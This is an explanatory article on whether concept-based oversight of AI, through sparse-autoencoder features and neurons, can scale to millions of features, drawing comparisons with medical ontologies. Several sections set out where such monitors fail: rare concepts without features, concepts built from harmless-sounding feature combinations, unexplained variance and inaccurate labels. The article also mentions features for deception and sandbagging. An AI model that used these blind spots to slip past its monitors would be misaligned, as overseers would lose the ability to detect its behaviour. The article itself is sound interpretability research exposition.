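# Can concept-based oversight of AI scale to millions of features?

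## Feature inventories and medical ontologies

Concept-based oversight means monitoring, searching, auditing or steering an AI model through labelled pieces of its internal activity. The idea comes from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model between input and output. A language model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers that nobody can interpret just by looking at them. Researchers can now break this activity into *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in code. A model's *feature inventory* is the full list of features extracted from it, with any labels they have, and can contain tens of millions of entries.

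A list that long needs people to name its entries, find duplicates, work out which entries are kinds of others, and correct mistakes. Medicine and biology have done this work for decades because they rely on *ontologies*, which are maintained lists of concepts with identifiers, names, definitions and stated relations. SNOMED CT, the most comprehensive clinical ontology, descends from a pathology vocabulary that the College of American Pathologists published in 1965 (Agrawal, 2018, *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*). Its documented errors and repairs are probably the nearest thing to evidence about what happens to a list of concepts once it has hundreds of thousands of entries and people depend on it.

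### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer outputs a list of numbers for the token, called *activations*. A single position in this list usually responds to many different concepts, as Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*.

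The common explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that each concept corresponds to a *direction*, a fixed set of proportions across the whole list of numbers, and that the model represents more concepts than it has numbers by using directions that are almost perpendicular to one another. A space of a few thousand dimensions has only a few thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If this is right, the concepts are present in the model, and finding them means recovering their directions.

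A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. The best-known large example comes from the AI developer Anthropic, where Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models. Their SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the activity *x* for one token and computes a strength for every feature *i*:

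$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here *e_i* is a list of learned weights, the dot measures how well the activity matches them, *b_i* is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. A feature whose match is too weak therefore stays silent. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity by adding up the directions *d_i* of the active features, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant *b*:

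$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these weights to make one quantity as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. Without the penalty, an SAE could rebuild each token's activity from thousands of weakly active features, and no reader could make sense of them. λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖*d_i*‖, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

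A toy case makes the trade visible. Hussein and colleagues use a question about *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, for which a model might draw on the concepts Shakespeare, literature and nature. Suppose the activity for one token of that question has just four numbers, (4, 1, 2.4, 0.1), that λ is 0.2, that the constant *b* is zero, and that the encoder switches on three features:

| Feature | Direction | Strength | Contribution |
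|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 3 | (1.8, 0, 2.4, 0) |
| Literature | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Nature | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Sum | | | (3.8, 1, 2.4, 0) |

The rebuilt activity is off by 0.2 in the first place and 0.1 in the fourth, so the error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. The penalty is 0.2 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 1.2, and the total is 1.25. Leaving out "nature" lowers the penalty by 0.2 but raises the error by 1, for a total of 2.05. Adding a fourth feature, say one for Python code with direction (0, 0, 0, 1) and strength 0.1, would remove the error in the fourth place but raise the total to 1.26, so that error is left unexplained.

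Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activity at the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activity.

Training produces a set of numbered directions without names. The loss contains no term for human meaning, so researchers have to find out afterwards whether a feature matches a concept that people have a word for. As Hussein and colleagues describe, they usually collect the texts on which a feature activates and ask a language model what those texts have in common. The answer becomes the feature's *label*.

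### What an ontology entry contains

An entry in SNOMED CT also starts from a number, such as 239873007 for osteoarthritis of the knee. The digits carry no human-readable meaning, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Logical Model*. This is deliberate, because patient records store the number, and *curators*, the people who add, correct and retire entries, can then change a concept's name without disturbing the records.

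Each SNOMED CT concept has one *fully specified name* in each language or dialect, and any number of synonyms. The fully specified name must be unambiguous, but it need not be a phrase doctors use. *Osteoarthritis, knee*, a page in the US government medical genetics database MedGen, lists the SNOMED CT names for this concept, including "Gonarthrosis", "Degenerative joint disease of knee" and "Knee DJD". Two concepts may share a synonym, in which case only the number distinguishes them. Some concepts also have a prose definition, which SNOMED International treats as optional.

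The formal definition consists of relations to other concepts. The most common is the *is-a link*, which makes one concept a kind of another. Find-A-Code's *Osteoarthritis of knee 239873007*, a medical-coding vendor's copy of the entry from before a 2024 revision, shows two chains of is-a links leading up from knee osteoarthritis. One goes through osteoarthritis to degenerative disorders of the musculoskeletal system, and the other goes through diseases of the knee joint to joint findings in general. A concept can therefore have several parents, so the hierarchies overlap rather than forming a single tree.

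Other relations, called *attributes*, give the concept's defining characteristics. In the same copy, osteoarthritis of the knee has the finding site "knee joint structure" and the associated morphology (the change in the tissue) "degenerative abnormality". SNOMED CT has more than 120 attributes. *ECLed*, which describes a query tool for the terminology, explains that each attribute has a rule for which concepts may have it and which values it may take. For example, a disorder can have a causative agent, but a body part cannot.

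SNOMED International calls a concept *defined* if its relations are enough to identify it. "Acute disease", for example, is a disease whose clinical course has a sudden onset or short duration, and any disease with such a course is an acute disease or a kind of one. A program called a classifier can use these definitions to derive further is-a links. Other concepts are *primitive*, meaning that their relations don't fully identify them. "Disease" and "drug action" have the same formal characteristics, a single is-a link to "clinical finding", so only their names and what people understand by them distinguish the two.

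### Four ontologies

Clinical software in more than eighty countries uses SNOMED CT codes to record diagnoses, findings and procedures. The December 2025 international edition of SNOMED CT had over 378,000 concepts, 1.39 million descriptions and 1.33 million relationships, according to Lee, Minshall and Lau (2026), *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework*.

The Gene Ontology describes what gene products do, where in the cell they do it, and which biological processes they take part in. It has tens of thousands of terms, which makes it much smaller than SNOMED CT.

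The NCI Thesaurus, the US National Cancer Institute's reference vocabulary, covers cancer research and care and a good deal of general medicine. Its concepts number in the low hundreds of thousands, the same range as SNOMED CT.

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links these vocabularies and many others so that software can query them together. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM) has published it since 1990. According to NLM's *UMLS 2026AA Release Available* (2026), the May 2026 release covers about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 sources.

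### What labelled features are for

People who want to oversee AI through features have at least four uses in mind, and these uses require different things from the feature inventory.

In *live monitoring*, software tracks a chosen set of features while the model is in use, and raises an alarm or stops the response when one of them passes a threshold. Only the tracked features need good labels, but each must activate only when its labeled concept is present, and must do so reliably.

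*Searching for unknown problems* means looking for something that nobody had thought to test. An investigator looks through the features that are active during some odd behaviour, or through the whole inventory. Missing or misleading labels cause the most trouble here, since a search by label cannot find an unlabelled feature.

*Auditing before release* is a systematic check of a finished model. The auditor goes through the features related to concerns such as deception, bias and dangerous knowledge, sees when they activate, and reports to whoever decides on the release. The auditor must also state what the check covered, and so needs some idea of what the inventory leaves out.

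*Steering* changes the model's behaviour. An operator raises or lowers a feature's strength, runs the decoder, and replaces the model's original activity with the rebuilt version. Hussein and colleagues demonstrate this by strengthening a feature for cats. If a feature's label is wrong, the operator doesn't know what effect the change will have.

All of these jobs need more than a list of plausible feature names. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and dangerous content, but they warn against reading much into the existence of such features, because a model can represent lying without lying. Similarly, their security features respond both to code with vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of vulnerabilities. A monitor on such a feature would go off when the model writes unsafe code, but it might also go off when the model explains how to write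 safe code.

### Where the comparison holds

The largest feature inventory for Claude 3 Sonnet has about ninety times as many entries as SNOMED CT has concepts. Many of those entries are dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, but the live ones still number about 12 million, some thirty times SNOMED CT's total. The UMLS is closer in size, with 3.53 million concepts. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026) notes that the UMLS links its source vocabularies without imposing a single ontology on them, so each keeps its own semantics. The UMLS is therefore a precedent for connecting millions of concepts, but SNOMED CT, the precedent for putting concepts into one consistent order, is an order of magnitude smaller.

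Medical concepts and AI features are hard to name for similar reasons. Curators at SNOMED International recently reviewed more than a hundred clinical findings caused by ethanol. According to the release notes, *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), they chose "ethanol" for the fully specified names, because the reference sources use it, and "alcohol" for the preferred term, because clinicians use it. A feature usually gets one short label, with no second name to specify exactly what it covers, so a reader who sees "alcohol" cannot know whether the feature responds to drinking, to the chemical or to both.

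Medical ontologies also accumulate duplicate and ambiguous entries. The December 2025 edition of SNOMED CT contained 38,888 retired concepts marked as duplicates and 32,800 marked as ambiguous, according to Lee and colleagues. The number of duplicates alone is about a tenth of the number of concepts in the edition. An ambiguous entry can resemble a feature that responds to several things at once. In November 2024, for example, curators retired "Cannula/tube/catheter, device" and pointed users to three separate concepts, one for each word (SNOMED International, *SNOMED CT November 2024 International Edition*, 2024).

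Some features are also more general than others, but SAE training doesn't record how they are related. Templeton and colleagues describe one feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, another for monuments and popular tourist attractions, and a third for transit infrastructure. The bridge belongs under both of the broader categories, just as osteoarthritis of the knee has two parents in a medical ontology. Anyone who wanted to find every feature related to transport would have to build these links first.

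Both kinds of list also change. SNOMED International publishes a new international edition every month, and NLM's *SNOMED CT International Edition* page lists November 2026 as the latest. A feature inventory changes whenever someone trains a new SAE or a new model to analyse. But SNOMED CT remains recognisably the same list from one edition to the next. Concept 239873007, which Find-A-Code says was added in January 2002, still means osteoarthritis of the knee. The number of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, 31164353, has a meaning only within one SAE, trained on one layer of one version of Claude.

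### Where it breaks down

Curators decide what an ontology concept means, and the history of osteoarthritis shows how much discretion they have. For years SNOMED CT classed it as a degenerative disease. Later research gave inflammation a larger role, and in the November 2024 edition the curators remodelled the concept as both degenerative and inflammatory. *Osteoarthritis*, a page in SNOMED International's editorial guide, now makes it a subtype of arthritis and cites UpToDate, a clinical reference work, as the authority for the change. Definitions also differ between other vocabularies. The definition that MedGen takes from MONDO, a disease ontology, calls osteoarthritis of the knee a "noninflammatory degenerative disease". The NCI Thesaurus defines it as an inflammation of the knee due to degeneration of the cartilage, at least in the copy on World Of Taxonomy's *Knee Osteoarthritis* page.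 The facts about cartilage constrain these definitions but don't settle them, and SNOMED International's decision determines what its code means.

Nobody can choose what a feature means in this way. A feature activates on some texts and not on others, and its label is a claim about that pattern which anyone with access to the model can check. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each activating text fitted the proposed description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They also changed the feature's strength and looked at whether the model's output changed accordingly. A language model can rate far more texts than any panel of clinicians could, which helps when there are millions of entries to audit. But because the rating only covers texts that activate the feature, it cannot reveal texts that contain the concept without activating it.

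The curators who disliked "cannula/tube/catheter" could retire it and use three separate concepts instead. An overseer who finds a feature that responds to a messy mixture of things can write a longer label or train another SAE, but cannot change the feature by editing its entry, because features are measured rather than defined. Even a perfectly accurate label would still describe a product of the SAE, whose features depend partly on its size and training. Templeton and colleagues say that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations, and better labels will not settle that question.

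Medical ontologies also differ from feature inventories in who uses them. Medical terms belong to a community that predates the ontology. Clinicians already talk about knee osteoarthritis, and hospitals, specialist societies and national agencies have their own reasons to care whether its entry is right. In its release notes, SNOMED International credits user requests and work with outside bodies such as Orphanet, which specialises in rare diseases, and the International League Against Epilepsy. A feature inventory is specific to one model. Its entries may match no established term, and the team that extracted them may be the only people who ever look at most of them, so a wrong label can remain for the life of the model without disrupting anyone's work.

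A small audience makes changes easier. When SNOMED International wanted to allow names longer than 255 characters, it held a public consultation and agreed a transition plan with its members, because the change could disrupt software built around the old limit. A feature inventory has few users, so its owner can relabel all of it without consulting anyone, but there may also be nobody to point out if the new labels are worse.

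## How many features a complete inventory would need

Researchers choose the number of features in an SAE before training it, so the size of a feature inventory doesn't measure how many concepts the model has. If an auditor finds no feature for a dangerous concept, the model may lack the concept, or the SAE may be too small to include a feature for it.

The best-known evidence comes from Templeton and colleagues, who in May 2024 compared SAEs of three sizes on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. That model is now several generations old. Its successors store a good deal more knowledge, so a complete inventory for one of them would probably have to be larger.

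### Larger inventories of the same model

| Features | Dead | Live |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest SAE had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead features, and they found many concepts that even the largest SAE had missed, so the smaller increase in live features doesn't mean that Claude was running out of concepts.

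London's boroughs are the researchers' best example of missing features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. To look for a concept's feature, the researchers gave the model a phrase naming the concept and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation referred specifically to the concept. A borough whose feature ranked sixth or lower, or had a poor explanation, would count as missing, so the true coverage may be somewhat above 60%.

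### The frequency rule

Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how often it comes up. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts nearly always had a feature and rare ones nearly never did. In between, the chance rose along an S-shaped curve, and it passed 50% at a frequency slightly below

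$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live features}}$$

This held for all three SAEs. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the three curves roughly coincided.

By this rule, an SAE needs about a million live features to represent a concept that appears once per million tokens. The smallest SAE had 1.03 million, so it had roughly an even chance of having a feature for the concept. The largest had almost twelve times as many as needed and would very probably have one.

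To include a feature for a concept that appears once per billion tokens, an SAE needs about a billion live features, 85 times as many as the largest SAE had. If 65% of its features were still dead, it would need nearly three billion in total. Such a concept would appear about a thousand times in a trillion tokens of training text, so it isn't especially obscure by that measure.

The computing power needed to train an SAE rises faster than the number of features. It is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of training data. Templeton and colleagues reason that the data must also grow in proportion to the number of features if each feature has to appear some fixed number of times before the SAE can learn it. An inventory 85 times as large would then take about 7,000 times as much computing power (85 × 85).

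*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding models through their components, but over the past year has moved towards work that could help safety within about eighteen months.

The rule has been a rough guide. The test used concepts that a single unambiguous word can express, such as "zinc", and nobody knows whether the rule holds for "deception" or "pretending to be less capable". The researchers also couldn't tell whether the threshold depends on Claude's training data or the SAEs', because both learned from very similar mixtures of text. If it depends on the SAE's data, a team worried about biological weapons could train an SAE on text full of biology and find rare concepts there without a billion features. This would help much less if the threshold depends on Claude's data.

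*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) provides some newer evidence on both points. It studied two large embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for search and comparison, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. Larger SAEs kept many of the features that smaller ones had found and added progressively rarer ones, as the frequency rule predicts. SAEs trained on different data shared the features that were common in both datasets, which suggests that the choice of data matters. But these SAEs are far smaller than the ones for Claude, so they can't confirm that the pattern continues to a billion features.

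A model can represent something even if the SAE has no single feature for it. A combination of active features can identify it instead. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. Some information may also sit in the part of the activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which was up to 35% of the variance in their work. In either case, an auditor who searches the labels for "New York City" would find nothing, even though the model has learned a lot about the city.

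### Counting every layer

All these figures are for a single layer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the other well-known large SAE of 2024, which has 16 million features and also covers just one layer, in GPT-4. But a model has dozens of layers, and a concept that matters near the end may not be visible in the middle.

Google's researchers have taken the opposite approach, training smaller SAEs at many more points within their models. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for the company's open Gemma 2 models. Together these had over 30 million features, many of which probably overlapped. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

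*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) did the same for the Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). It placed SAEs at three points in every layer: after the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens; after the MLP block, which processes each token separately; and on the *residual stream*, the running total to which both blocks add their output. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven of Alibaba's open Qwen models, but at only one point per layer.

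| Model | Features per SAE | SAEs counted | Total features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 1 | 16 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million | 1 | 34 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 131,072 | 48 (one per layer) | 6.3 million |
| Gemma 3 27B | 262,144 | 186 (three in each of 62 layers) | 49 million |

The table's Gemma total counts only one version of the widest SAE available at every layer, although Google released several versions of each SAE. It also omits the million-feature SAEs, which are available for only four layers.

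Gemma 3 27B therefore has a larger inventory than Claude 3 Sonnet, but almost certainly a less complete one. If the frequency rule holds for Gemma, an SAE with 262,144 features will tend to miss concepts that appear less than once in about 260,000 tokens. The largest Claude SAE tended to capture concepts up to about 45 times rarer. Covering more layers mostly duplicates common concepts, though it also adds whatever is specific to each layer.

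An inventory that covered every layer with a large SAE would be enormous. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many layers Claude 3 Sonnet has, but if it had sixty, a 34-million-feature SAE on each would give two billion features, about 700 million of them live. That would still leave out most of the concepts that appear once per billion tokens.

Part of this multiplication is avoidable. A *cross-layer transcoder* is a relative of the SAE that predicts the outputs of the MLP blocks, and each of its features can contribute to the output of several layers. A concept that persists across layers can then have one entry instead of dozens. However, the number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, and McDougall and colleagues trained full versions only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. When they instead joined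 single-layer inventories into multi-layer ones, they got many features that represented roughly the same concept at different layers. To reduce this duplication, they went through the layers in order and, for each feature they chose, excluded the most similar features in later layers.

The largest models pose a further problem because training an SAE on even one layer takes a lot of data. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes training an SAE on one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire recorded the layer's activity on 3 billion tokens, which filled about 33 terabytes after compression. A concept that appears once per billion tokens would appear about three times in that sample, giving an SAE very few examples to learn from.

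### Neurons as a fixed list

The need for so many features depends on the superposition hypothesis, which several groups challenged in 2026. They returned to the model's own *neurons*, the units inside the MLP blocks. Each neuron computes one number from the block's input, multiplies a fixed direction by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. A model's designers decide how many neurons it has, so a complete list of them has a fixed length.

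In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs for subject-verb agreement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how much more likely it was to continue with the correct verb form than the wrong one. They estimated each neuron's effect on this difference, kept the most important neurons, and set all the others to their average activity. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the difference almost completely.

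The experiment on subject-verb agreement required about as few neurons as SAE features. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the output of the MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together, which made the necessary set about a hundred times larger. Subject-verb agreement is one of the most common patterns in English, so the experiment doesn't show whether neurons also represent rare concepts neatly.

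Cammarata makes a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called *poles*. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things started with one concept and spread to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count.

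*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also on text about the biblical writer of John's Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

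If these researchers are right that neurons can serve as the features, the inventory becomes much smaller. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of their neurons 23 open models need. Its figures for Gemma 3 27B imply that the model has about 1.3 million neurons, or 2.7 million poles, compared with 49 million SAE features. Two teams would also work from the same numbered list without first training a dictionary. Because the neurons are the model's own parts, none of the MLP blocks' activity would be left over as reconstruction error.

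Even so, many of these neurons take part in every prediction. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off weakly active neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such models send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, called "experts". Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%.

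inneratom-ai allowed other models the same 2.9% and found that larger ones could manage with a smaller share of their neurons but needed more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. For a person or program trying to explain one decision, the second number matters more. It works out at about 4,600 neurons per layer, against fewer than 300 active features in each SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, although the SAEs left a good deal of the activity unexplained.

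A fixed list doesn't guarantee coverage. Cammarata retrained an image model at sizes that differed by up to 300-fold and found that smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one that covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for specific cars. If language models behave similarly, a model with a million neurons has no separate neuron for most of what it represents, and the neurons that respond to a London borough probably respond to other places too. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Most of those neurons represented related concepts, so the fact was still readable, but only to someone who knew which neurons to read together.

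A feature inventory would also miss some of the model's activity. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and expects to find it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs compression most because it carries the results of every layer. On that view, neurons are a sensible inventory of what the MLP blocks compute, but a monitor that reads the residual stream would still have to distinguish more concepts than the stream has dimensions.

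In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, each neuron still needs a correct label, and each new model has a new set of neurons to label.

### Composing concepts instead of listing them

Neither a larger SAE nor a list of neurons is likely to have an entry for every concept, so an overseer will have to describe some concepts as combinations. Medical ontologists do this routinely, because the combinations of disease, body part and side of the body multiply quickly. With 100 joint diseases, 50 joints and two sides, listing every combination would take 10,000 entries. *Post-coordination* lets users build the combinations they need from only 152 entries, one for each disease, joint and side.

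SNOMED CT has a formal grammar for combining existing concepts into expressions. A clinician's software can record osteoarthritis of the left knee by adding the attribute "finding site", with the value "left knee joint", to the entry for osteoarthritis. SNOMED International doesn't have to create a new concept, and the expression shows how its parts fit together.

The known drawback is that one meaning can have several expressions. Another system might start from osteoarthritis of the knee and give the site as "knee joint" with the laterality "left". Both expressions describe the same patient, but a search for one will miss the other unless software works out that they are equivalent. A classifier can do this when the concepts are fully defined, but it may fail when one is primitive.

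An SAE already composes concepts more loosely, by adding up active features, but the sum does not record how those features relate to each other. If a text describes someone who leaves Chicago for a farm in New York state, the features for "large city" and "New York state", which together identify New York City, could both be active, and the sum would not show that they refer to different places. A SNOMED CT expression avoids this confusion by stating which attribute each value belongs to.

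The problem of one concept being expressed through different combinations of features also gets worse. A model might represent New York City through its size and state in one context and through its boroughs or its stock exchange in another. A monitor for a rare and dangerous concept would need to recognise every combination the model actually uses, including those made entirely of harmless-sounding features. Features have no formal definitions that a classifier could use to work out which combinations are equivalent.

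There are too many combinations to label in advance. Twelve million live features form about 72 trillion pairs, not counting larger groups, and a single token with 300 active features has almost 45,000 pairs. Overseers can still write a combination for a concept they have thought of and test it on examples, so post-coordination is more useful for live monitoring than for finding problems nobody has anticipated.

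## How features get their names, and how accurate the names are

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models write most of the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues published an open-source pipeline that writes and scores labels, and compared its labels with human ones.

### From activating texts to a label

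The pipeline first runs the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature activates. That sample is small for an SAE with many features. When Paulo and colleagues used it on SAEs with 131,000 features per layer for Gemma 2 9B, on average 15% of a layer's features never activated, and another 15% activated no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never activated, so most of the features that never activated in the first sample do respond to some text.

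Bigger inventories need bigger samples because they include rarer concepts. A concept that appears once per million tokens would turn up about ten times in a sample of 10 million tokens, too few for the next step.

That step takes 40 passages on which the feature activates, each 32 tokens long. The pipeline marks the tokens where the feature is active, lists how strongly it activates on each, and asks a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, for a short description of the pattern. The prompt includes worked examples. In one, the marked words are idioms such as "over the moon", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". Paulo and colleagues expect passages this short to fail for features that depend on longer text.

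### Testing the label as a classifier

A good label should let a reader predict where the feature activates. To test this, Paulo and colleagues gathered 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its range of activation strengths, and 100 that don't. A language model then had to tell them apart using only the label.

In *detection scoring*, the model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the label. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on either test.

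A label's fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply. One feature's label described verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could match a marked "is" to the description. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because nearly every passage contains a linking verb and the label didn't specify which ones count.

| Features and labeller | Fuzzing (median) | Detection (median) |
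|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B, people | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.83 |

People labelled only 100 features, and their labels scored no higher than those from the larger language models. This suggests that better-written labels won't raise the scores much. Either many features can't be described in a short phrase, or the scorer can't apply the phrase well.

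Neurons scored lower than SAE features. Even when Paulo and colleagues counted only the 32 most active neurons for each token of Gemma 2 9B, the median scores were 0.62 and 0.59. This fits poorly with Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, although that estimate is for a different model.

A detection score of 0.74 also overstates how well a label works on ordinary text, because half the test passages activate the feature. In ordinary text, most features are active less than 0.1% of the time. Suppose someone using the label correctly classifies 74% of the passages that activate the feature and 74% of those that don't. Out of a million passages, 1,000 of which activate the feature, they would correctly pick 740 and wrongly pick about 260,000. This problem affects auditors who use the label to predict what the feature responds to, but not live monitors, which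 read the feature directly.

### Labelling effects instead of causes

Some features are easier to describe by what they do to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma produce words about reputation, though the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. For such features they use *intervention scoring*. They strengthen the feature while the model writes, show a language model what the model has written, and calculate how much more probable the label has become:

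$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the feature strengthened})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\right]$$

Here *z* is the label, *p* is the probability that the scoring model assigns to it after reading the text, and 𝔼 is an average over many prompts. Comparisons between features have to use interventions that shift the model's predictions by the same amount. Otherwise a feature could get a high score only because the experimenters had amplified it until the model repeated a few words.

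Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low score for a label based on activating texts may therefore mean that the labeller should have looked at the feature's effect on the model's output instead. Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron has the same problem. A complete entry would need two labels, one for monitoring and one for steering, but most inventories have room for only one.

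### What $200 buys

Writing labels for features is cheap. Paulo and colleagues estimate that labelling a million features costs $200, which is probably a little low. Their scoring costs imply a price of about 35 cents per million tokens. At that price, the 40 example passages used to label each feature would alone cost over $400 per million features.

Checking a million labels with both detection and fuzzing costs about $12,600 when Llama 3.1 70B is the scorer ($588 per 100,000 features for detection and $676 for fuzzing). That is some sixty times the quoted price of writing the labels. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, it would cost about $117,000. Using a small model to measure how similar the label is to each passage costs about $500 per million labels, but its scores agreed only weakly with human ratings.

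The $200 also excludes the cost of running the model over the sample text, storing the activations, rewriting labels that fail, and paying people to review the results. The total cost of an audit should include these items, several of which grow with the number of features.

### Too narrow, too vague, or shared

The choice of example passages affects a feature's label. A labeller given only the strongest activations tends to describe them precisely and miss the rest. For one Gemma feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. Examples from the full range of activation strengths also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The label that covered these scored 0.93 on detection, while the narrower label scored 0.74.

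Sampling more widely can also hide the pattern. Another feature's strongest examples were about food, often leftovers, and a label based on them scored 0.89 on detection. When the labeller was given examples from the whole range, it produced a vague description of words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. Labels based on wider samples scored slightly better on average, but no single sampling rule suited every feature.

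Even an accurate label may not distinguish its feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two small models. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers, but the researchers' notes show that these features differ. One activates in algebra, another in scientific text and code, and others predict words such as "are" and "were".

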